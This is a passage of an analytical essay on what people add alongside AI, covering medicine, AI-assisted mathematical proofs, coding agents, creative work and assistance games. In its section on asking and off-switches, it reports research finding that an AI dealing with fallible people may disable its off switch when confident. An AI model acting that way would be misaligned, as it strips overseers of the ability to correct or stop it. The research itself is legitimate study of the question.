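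That limit seems too strict. The doctors in the example are right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong, so the opportunity is 6 per cent and an oracle would score 98.5 per cent. The error correlation is only about 0.10, compared with 0.33 for the insurance assessor. The audit tests whether a hospital can treat the model as a fully independent check, and a doctor and a model can fail that test even if each could correct many of the other's errors. The limit is also hard to apply. By the proposal's own calculation, a doctor and a model with perfectly independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right diagnosis for that many patients.

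The counts would still be worth having, but Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published them. The nearest evidence they cite is a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors resembled one another's more than they resembled physicians'. Shi and colleagues found much the same with laypeople. This pattern suggests that a doctor may be a more useful check on an AI than a second AI.

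### The case against supervision

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, thinks such checking will soon do more harm than good. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the JAMA article of August 2026 mentioned earlier, he and three co-authors predict that AI alone may soon outperform physicians. They also write that keeping a human in the loop to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

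Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can add mistakes of their own. Meehl gave the same warning about weaker formulas, and the chess player who overruled a much stronger program had the same problem. The argument is sound if the AI has accurate information about the patient, but it doesn't apply to doctors who overrule the AI only when they know a decisive fact it lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

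Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the article's evidence. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Both results compare AI alone with doctors alone. To support its claim that doctors make AI worse, the article cites the trial by Goh and colleagues, the review of 106 experiments described earlier, which ends in mid-2023, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The 2025 review found only that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, not that they did worse. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians,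 according to epocrates. It also warns that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to supervise it.

Many doctors were furious. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* objected to the authors' financial interests and added that Emanuel is a partner in a firm that invests in healthcare. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that much of what JAMA prints comes from people who profit from what they recommend, and that it is "absolutely" possible for doctors to overrule AI and make outcomes worse. In October, six physician groups, including the American Medical Association, protested against portraying AI as smarter than doctors (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

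The physician Sumant Ranji gave a more useful reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He wrote that hospitals have learned from decades of work on the quality of care that doing better on what they measure does not necessarily make patients better. He cited a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The result is a good reason to distrust any claim about "the best medical care", on either side, that is based on scores for written cases. It is not evidence that clinicians should stay in charge, because the AI in that trial was assisting them.

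### Who gathers the facts?

The JAMA article criticises a book on medical AI by the physician Robert Wachter. Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors at diagnosis and management when given "a curated set of facts", but objects that somebody has to curate them. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler, and the exchange is largely about a trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford.

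In that trial, laypeople described a medical case to a chatbot and tried to work out what was wrong. The chatbot was substantially worse at diagnosing the case from their descriptions than from the written case itself. Wachter thinks this is because patients usually don't know which details matter, so a physician has to draw them out.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the trial "just a bad study" because its participants were not ill. They were relaying symptoms they had read about, so "the worst headache of their life" could reach the chatbot as a bad headache. They argue that a real patient would have described it properly. This is a fair criticism of the design, and the trial may well exaggerate the problem, but the problem also exists outside the trial. Parents describe their children's symptoms, carers describe those of people with dementia, and someone with the worst headache of her life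 may not think to mention that it came on suddenly.

A better solution is an AI that questions patients, as Google's AMIE is built to do. Researchers compared AMIE with primary care physicians in 159 text conversations with actors playing patients. Specialists who judged the conversations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the main complaint 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the physicians. For past medical history the figures were 85 and 50 per cent, and for medication 68 and 45 per cent. But *Beyond autonomy* points out that AMIE had unlimited time and no real patients, and that the conversations were all by text, which is not how most doctors take a history. The actors also had scripts, so they always had the relevant information to give when asked for it.

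Emanuel and Baker-Butler's strongest evidence comes from 461 real online visits that Zeltzer and colleagues studied. An AI questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with the AI's recommendations available, and reviewers rated the physicians' decisions as worse than the AI's. Nobody had organized the facts beforehand. However, Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that in this kind of virtual urgent care test, the complaints were simple, mainly coughs and urinary problems, and the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21 per cent of cases. Somebody still had to treat those patients. Doctors also can't press on a patient's abdomen online, so they lose some of the information that they would normally have and the AI would not.

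Results from hospitals are less encouraging, though some are old. In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested models on 2,400 real cases, including how well the models gathered information. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) conclude from those results in *AI Consilium* that accurate diagnosis does not guarantee adequate performance across the whole course of a decision. An anonymous commenter on Prasad's essay put it more strongly, writing that the models' performance "collapsed" once they had to collect the facts themselves. The commenter also cites a score of 56 per cent for AMIE in a test on 100 real patients, but does not explain what the score measures. Newer systems aim to do more than diagnose. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (June 2026), Topol welcomed two papers in *Nature* on medical AI agents, one from the AMIE group.

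The anonymous reader also makes the best argument for keeping a doctor. An expert has already checked that the facts in a written case are complete and true, so the physician in a trial has no false facts to correct. Real records contain errors that doctors copy from one note to the next for years, and the reader had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. The physician in a clinic may be the only one trying to establish what is true. What she learns is private information, less dramatic than a broken leg but probably far more common. This advantage may not last, since an AI with access to the patient and the whole record could also ask which entry is right. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases.

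He puts more weight on what patients value besides diagnosis and choice of treatment. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, makes a similar point in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. Someone has to examine the patient, find out which risks she would rather take, and persuade her to take a drug that makes her dizzy. Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision. Parsons and Rodman, two physicians quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), say an AI cannot do this, however accurate it becomes.

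People's advantage over AI in persuading patients is less secure than it seems. In a randomised trial reported by Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The AI could probably check in with patients far more often than a clinic could, and for many chronic diseases frequent contact may matter more than having a brilliant doctor.

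A patient who needs a person may not need a physician. Prasad guesses that an oncologist spends about 5 per cent of the week in long conversations about the end of life, and doubts that all of these conversations require an oncologist. He imagines the JAMA paper proposing an AI with a local nurse, chosen for her bedside manner, who visits patients at home. Many patients might prefer a home visit to sitting in a waiting room.

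## What do people add in research, software and creative work?

Researchers can mark a diagnosis right or wrong once they know what the patient had. Nobody can judge a mathematician's decision to spend three years on one problem rather than another until at least the end of those years, and a short story never has a correct answer to compare it with. People who expect AI to overtake them at finding answers often say that they will still provide direction by choosing which problem to work on, judging which approach looks promising, and keeping enough variety that everybody does not try the same thing. Scientists call the ability to guess right about problems and approaches "research taste".

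Mathematics is a good place to look for what people add. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that experts had thought were decades away, and one of the mathematicians involved had recorded who did what.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies the best possible bound on the error in estimates of how many prime numbers there are below a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his statement.

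By this account, Alpöge started the work by trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler problem of the same kind. He then "guided us to the right situation", where the same combination might work on the real problem. After that, Claude began to leave him in awe, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gave one example. In 1969 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove a statement related to the hypothesis, about the number of points on a curve. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody has a good way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated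 the repeats with a chain of "theta lifts", a standard construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a count of primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and said there had been tens of such moments.

Claude had some of the central ideas, whereas Licklider foresaw a partnership in which people form the hypotheses and computers do the routine work. The starting point also came only partly from Alpöge. His own timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and reaches the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, so part of his contribution may have been to recognize how someone else's result could be used.

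This account relies entirely on the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude. But he gave up much of the credit he could have claimed by attributing the most striking steps to Claude. A full record of the conversations would be better evidence.

### Five parts of the work

Twelve days later, Google DeepMind began posting two papers on a different problem in number theory. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. This is no longer true if one adds √−5 to the number system, because 6 is then both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in such a system. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. DeepMind's agents proved one of their predictions, that in systems built from the square root of a negative number, the class group contains on average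 exactly two elements that give 1 when raised to the fifth power. Mathematicians had proved the version for the third power in 1971 but had been unable to prove the one for the fifth.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the papers to Cogentic, a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A Chinese report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), names Pagano as the only human collaborator. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the papers themselves, the agents generated the arguments. Pagano's guidance could still have been anything from naming the problem to supplying the decisive idea.

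The work can be divided into five parts. The fourth relies on Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

| Part of the work | Riemann hypothesis | Cohen–Lenstra prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Riemann posed it in 1859, and Alpöge chose to attempt it | Cohen and Lenstra posed it in 1984 |
| Approach | Alpöge found the starting point, and Claude added central ideas | The agents, with guidance from Pagano |
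| Proof | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude well ahead by the end | The agents |
| Check | Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, and outsiders checked it | The agents wrote the main theorems in Lean |
| Explanation | Outside mathematicians have begun one, with help from AI | Two papers, 261 pages in all |

Neither case tests whether people choose problems better than AI does, because any list of unsolved problems would have included both. If Alpöge's choice took taste, it was in the timing. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Seeing that the problem was within reach in October 2026 was therefore very valuable, unless Alpöge was lucky. Other people have presumably asked an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis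 and failed, but their attempts go unreported.

### Could Claude have done it without him?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, because the solution required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He is right that Alpöge did more than state the problem and wait. But the success of a guided attempt does not show that an unguided one would have failed.

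To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same model on the same problem without Alpöge, with the same amount of computing and the same number of tries. It could also pair the model with a less gifted mathematician to see how much depended on Alpöge. Even 20 failed runs without guidance would be limited evidence that the model needed help, because each run could still have had a 14 per cent chance of success. At that rate, all 20 would fail about one time in 20. A company can also afford many runs, and even with a 1 per cent success rate, 300 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, provided they did not all get stuck in the same place.

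The closest thing to an unguided attempt came earlier, when Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found something new about the zeta function's zeros. It wrote up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then did. The failure is only weak evidence that guidance mattered later, since the earlier attempt may have had an older model, less time or fewer recent results to build on.

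Other results from the same autumn involved much less human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google posted six papers in November with "no human involvement beyond the initial prompt". One improved on a 1992 result about how fast a computer can factor whole numbers. These problems may have been easier than the Riemann Hypothesis, but people had failed to solve them for decades.

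A company may also be able to replace an expert's sense of which direction to pursue with a very large number of attempts. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarizes how OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked at once, in groups that explored different variants of the problem. The search reused an intermediate result on a related equation, and a coding agent, Codex, passed insights between groups. The agents had a proposed solution after 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether this work drew on private Codex sessions that he and Alpöge had held. If so, some of the direction came from people who weren't counted as contributors.

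Alpöge probably brought the proof forward. Whether by weeks or by years, one success cannot tell us.

### What Lean can check, and what it can't

The insurance assessor made the joint result worse because she could not tell when to overrule the AI. In mathematics, Lean largely removes that problem by checking proofs. If either partner has a complete, correct proof, Lean can verify it, so the other partner's bad ideas may waste time but cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. This may be why a person can still be useful beside an AI that outpaces him. However, Lean can't determine which unfinished approach is worth another week of work, so taste still matters before the proof is finished.

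People had little of the checking left to do. Alpöge's proof filled 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling them all and running them through two independent checking programs, which found no errors. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein explained why it does. This is a small job compared with reading 17 million lines, but a mistake there would make the rest worthless. A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written argument.

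Most mathematics has no Lean version while people are working on it, so Lean cannot check models' arguments for errors. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the language models he uses in his research still need "considerable supervision". When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find errors in it and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as a vote, because their errors are not independent, as Shi and colleagues also found.

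People now also use AI to check human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

Explanation lags furthest behind. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it treats thirteen of the main steps as assumptions. Quanta Magazine reported that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called an earlier paper "poorly written"; Alpöge had used Claude to write it, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Experts have done better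 with an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. They have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and make understanding, judgment, vision and communication their main work. The proposal mixes two reasons for people to be central, their skills and the purpose of mathematics. Writing a clear explanation is a skill, and an AI may come to do it better than any professor. But if the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, then people have to do the understanding, however good the machines' explanations become. Benchmarks can't refute this second reason,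 because it is a claim about the aims of mathematics.

### Steering coding agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of programmers' sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work in response to a message), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. But experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate for newcomers. They had apparently stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong.

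About a third of people's interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and only about one in twenty changed the requirements. Once the work has started, people seem to add facts about their own systems more often than new aims, which are mostly in the original request. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, typically to offer a choice between approaches. In those cases people still chose according to their own taste, but the agent decided when to ask.

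These figures don't show what the interruptions achieved. People probably interrupt more often during difficult tasks, so comparing sessions with many and few interruptions would be misleading. Within Anthropic, people intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help, or its users may have learned to write better instructions. A company could measure the effect of corrections by withholding a random selection of them and comparing the finished code.

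### Judging research ideas

The best-known comparison of research proposals dates from 2024 and is now somewhat old. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had experts in language processing write research ideas and had an AI generate others on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know the source, rated the AI's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than those for the experts' ideas, which eliminated the AI's lead.

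So the experts who wrote proposals had an advantage that didn't show in the proposals themselves. But the result also casts doubt on experts' research taste, because the reviewers were experts too, and they had preferred ideas that turned out to be no better. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic were distinct. Models have improved greatly since, so the scores are weak evidence of how a proposal from a late-2026 model would fare.

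In the more recent social-science study described earlier, senior experts were right on some questions of scientific taste that specially trained models got wrong, but nobody had a rule for telling when to rely on the experts. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) still credits people with "the identification of questions that are important rather than merely tractable". King has spent two decades building robots that do science, so he has no obvious reason to overstate what human scientists contribute. A question's importance also depends partly on what society should value, which more data cannot settle.

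### One good idea or many different ones

Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease. Without AI, they come up with ten different ideas, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Suppose AI raises each idea's chance to 15 per cent, but the laboratories converge on only three ideas. The chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent, so patients are worse off even though every laboratory has a better idea. The laboratories would need at least seven different improved ideas to do better than they did without AI.

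The quality of a single work and the variety across many works are therefore separate measurements, and AI can raise one while lowering the other. In the 2024 meta-analysis, joint systems did somewhat better on creative tasks, but that result does not show how varied their work was.

A 2026 experiment at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI. Those with AI produced more, but the human pairs' work was more original and more diverse. One reason may be that the pairs included 136 people with different memories and habits, whereas the other group had 72 people who presumably all used the same AI. The comparison shows what happens when an AI replaces one of two people, but not what the remaining person adds to the AI.

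An earlier experiment measured quality and variety separately. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more similar to one another. A writer who wants a better story therefore has reason to use AI ideas, while an editor compiling an anthology might prefer that fewer contributors did.

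Using several models helps less than one might hope, because even models from different companies have overlapping ideas, just as they make overlapping errors. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. People can therefore contribute without being better writers than the AI, since an ordinary metaphor that no model would have produced adds more to the collection than another excellent one about a river.

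*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2024 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Each proposal was probably more balanced, but the company lost a source of variety among the proposals.

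On average, then, someone who already had the AI gained almost nothing from a human partner. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, which matter more than the average to a company that will launch only one or two products.

The experiment is good evidence of augmentation, but it cannot show synergy because none of the four groups consisted of AI alone. An AI working by itself might have scored 0.2 or 0.6. Adding an AI-only group would have been inexpensive, since it needed no employees.

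## Must people set the goals and answer for the results?

People may belong in a joint system because its results should serve them, or because somebody has to answer for what goes wrong. Neither reason requires them to be more skilled than the AI. A company can drop a partner who no longer improves its product ideas, but it still needs its customers because it makes the products for them. But if people matter only because they know what they want, an AI that learns to predict their wishes could fill that role too. A right to decide would be harder to replace, since predicting someone's choice well does not entitle anyone to make it for her.

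### Learning what a person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses and narrows them by watching her. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, so 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes two paperclips because she likes them best, the robot can't tell whether her preference is slight or strong. It makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her. She does better to make one of each, so that the robot makes 50 of each. Her own two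 items are then worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. A person in an assistance game therefore contributes most by teaching the robot what she wants, even when that means doing her own part slightly worse.

Early versions of the game had around ten or fewer possible settings for the reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

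### When asking stops being worthwhile

Whether an AI should ask before acting depends on how sure it is. Suppose an AI assistant could book its user a non-refundable holiday. The trip is worth 100 to her if she wants it and −100 if she doesn't, and not booking is worth 0.

| AI's estimate of the chance that she wants the trip | Best average result without asking | Asking, if she always answers correctly | Asking, if she answers wrongly 5% of the time |
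|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 95% | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 99% | 98 | 99 | 94 |

If she never makes a mistake, the AI always does at least as well by asking her as by acting on its own. But as the AI becomes more certain, the benefit of asking falls from 50 to only 1, which even a minor interruption to her would outweigh. If she sometimes presses the wrong button, asking stops helping when the AI is 95 per cent sure, and at 99 per cent it makes her worse off. Like the insurance assessor, she then introduces more errors than she corrects.

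In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their robot can act at once, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by preventing her from switching it off. If she makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to wait only while it is unsure enough about what she wants. They give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found that an AI dealing with imperfectly rational people will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

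Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an AI might be exactly right about what a person wants and still lack an important fact. The assistant may correctly predict that its user would love a week in Lisbon but be missing the fact that her sister is getting married that week. This is private information again, which the AI could get from her calendar.

These games don't give the person a right to be asked. The assistant that is 99 per cent sure still tries to give its user what she wants, so her wishes still set its aim, but she no longer has authority over the booking.

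Real systems also serve people who want different things. Suppose an AI sets the heating in a shared flat to the average of what two flatmates request. One wants 18 degrees and asks for it. The other wants 22, so he asks for 26, which brings the average to 22. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such cases, and study how far people will exaggerate when doing so has a downside for them. An AI that could read both flatmates' minds would end the exaggeration, but somebody would still have to decide that the average is fair, which is a choice about goals.

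### How well AI predicts people's preferences

By late 2026 AI could predict many of a person's opinions fairly well if it had a lot of information about that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and survey answers to predict their answers to other questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time, while guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. People who answered the same questions again two weeks later gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, so the model's accuracy was about two thirds of the way from that guessing baseline to people's own consistency.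 The model did no better than guessing the average when it predicted how people would play economic games for real money.

Older models did much worse on less familiar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it act as that person's "digital twin" in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between person and twin averaged 0.20. Twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the centre.

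A twin can look accurate without knowing much about its owner, because people answer many questions alike and a model can get most of those answers right for anyone. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore compared models with a simple rule that predicts the average answer to each question for everybody. The rule did better in all four of their data sets. They then looked at individual quirks, such as liking jazz or disliking coriander more than most people do. These quirks were fairly stable over about four weeks, but the model, given a long profile of each person, recovered only about a tenth of them, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

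Park and colleagues probably got better results because they used a newer model and their interviews covered related subjects, although they removed closely overlapping questions. Ahn and colleagues also found that models did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions. With the full interviews and surveys, differences in accuracy by education and income were under 3 percentage points. The difference by political ideology was 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently people answered.

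A model can predict most individuals' votes correctly and still be wrong about how groups voted. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use profiles of 5,141 voters to predict their choices in the 2020 US presidential election. Its predictions were correct for 85 per cent of them, and its overall vote share was off by only 3 points. But its Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 10.8 points too low among people with at most a high school education. It was 13.5 points too high among Native American voters, though there were only 89 of them.

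Asking the model five times did not help, because it nearly always gave the same answer. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the error for Native American voters. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42 per cent, but leaving out race made the racial errors worse. Anyone replacing a poll with such a model would therefore have to know in advance which facts about people increase its errors.

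### A correct forecast is not an election

Even if an AI made none of these mistakes and could predict every vote in an election, most people would still object if the government cancelled the vote and installed the predicted winner. One explanation is that voting gives somebody office as well as reporting a preference, much as a signature makes a contract. Someone is not bound by a contract just because a forecast accurately predicted that she would sign it.

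Consent to medical treatment works in a similar way. A surgeon wrongs a patient if he operates without asking her when she is awake and able to answer, even if he knows she would agree. He needs her permission, and knowing her wishes does not replace it. Asking also gives her a chance to think, and some people have no settled preference until somebody asks.

A sceptic could reply that elections matter only because nobody can trust the forecast, since a government could rig the model, whereas voters can watch the count. This is a good reason to hold elections, but it would weaken if everyone could check the forecasts. Anyone who thinks cancelling the election would still be wrong is relying on the argument from authority. Better predictions cannot refute that argument, because it is about who is entitled to decide.

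People also vote for reasons that a summary of their opinions leaves out. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model's recommendation matched the actual vote of just over a third of German respondents. The recommendations were advice, not forecasts, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. They could not reflect the damage the liberal FDP had suffered in government, for instance, or the stigma of voting for the far-right AfD. But the model recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of respondents, compared with 19 per cent for a method based on expert judgments, so some of the mismatch may come from the model itself.

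### Letting others decide

The strongest objection to the argument from authority is that people constantly accept decisions they did not make. Savers let fund managers invest for them, citizens let politicians vote on laws, and doctors operate on unconscious accident victims because the victims would presumably agree. It seems inconsistent to accept these decisions but reject those of an AI that predicts people's wishes more accurately than the managers, politicians and doctors do.

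However, the savers and citizens did authorise somebody, and they can usually withdraw that authority later. The accident victim authorised nobody, but nobody could ask her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes the usual rule for adults, which is that patients decide for themselves if they can, and when a patient has lost that ability, a relative tries to make the choice she would have made. Presumed consent is only a fallback for when asking is impossible.

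When nobody can ask the patient what she wants, accuracy matters a great deal, and there may be a good case for using AI to predict her wishes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people who decide for a patient, even close relatives, rarely predict her wishes correctly more than 68 per cent of the time. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6 per cent of the time and did better than their partners, but it was still wrong about nearly three people in ten. Patients' wishes can also change after they last expressed them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

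A model's predictions can also reflect patterns in a patient's group rather than the patient's own wishes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model that learned this pattern could wrongly predict what a particular Black patient wants.

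Some bioethicists want to train a language model on the patient's own messages and writings instead. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient wrote something relevant, her family can read it directly, and if she didn't, the model can only guess from what similar people want. This is mostly convincing, but a family that has to decide overnight cannot read ten years of emails. An AI that found the relevant ones and showed them to the family, without adding its own conclusion, would avoid much of the problem.

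A friend who orders someone a coffee without asking is a harder case for the argument from authority. He predicted what she wanted when he could easily have asked her. Hardly anybody would mind, because little is at stake and she can send the coffee back. An AI agent may make hundreds of choices like this in a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop using it. Users therefore have to be able to authorise whole classes of decisions at once.

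Some researchers would extend this to politics. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies digital twins that could represent citizens on individual policies. In an experiment based on Brazil's 2022 election, language models that are now old predicted people's choices better than a rule that assumed they agreed with everything their side's candidate proposed. Such a twin would be a citizen's proxy, like the one a shareholder appoints for a company meeting, if she appointed it, could see its votes and could dismiss it. A twin that the state built from her data without asking would only forecast her vote, even if it voted exactly as the proxy did.

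The argument from authority therefore protects people's right to choose who makes decisions, but doesn't require them to make many decisions themselves. A citizen who appointed a twin at eighteen and never looked at it again would formally satisfy the argument. Whether she still controlled anything is a separate question that needs its own tests.

### The moral crumple zone

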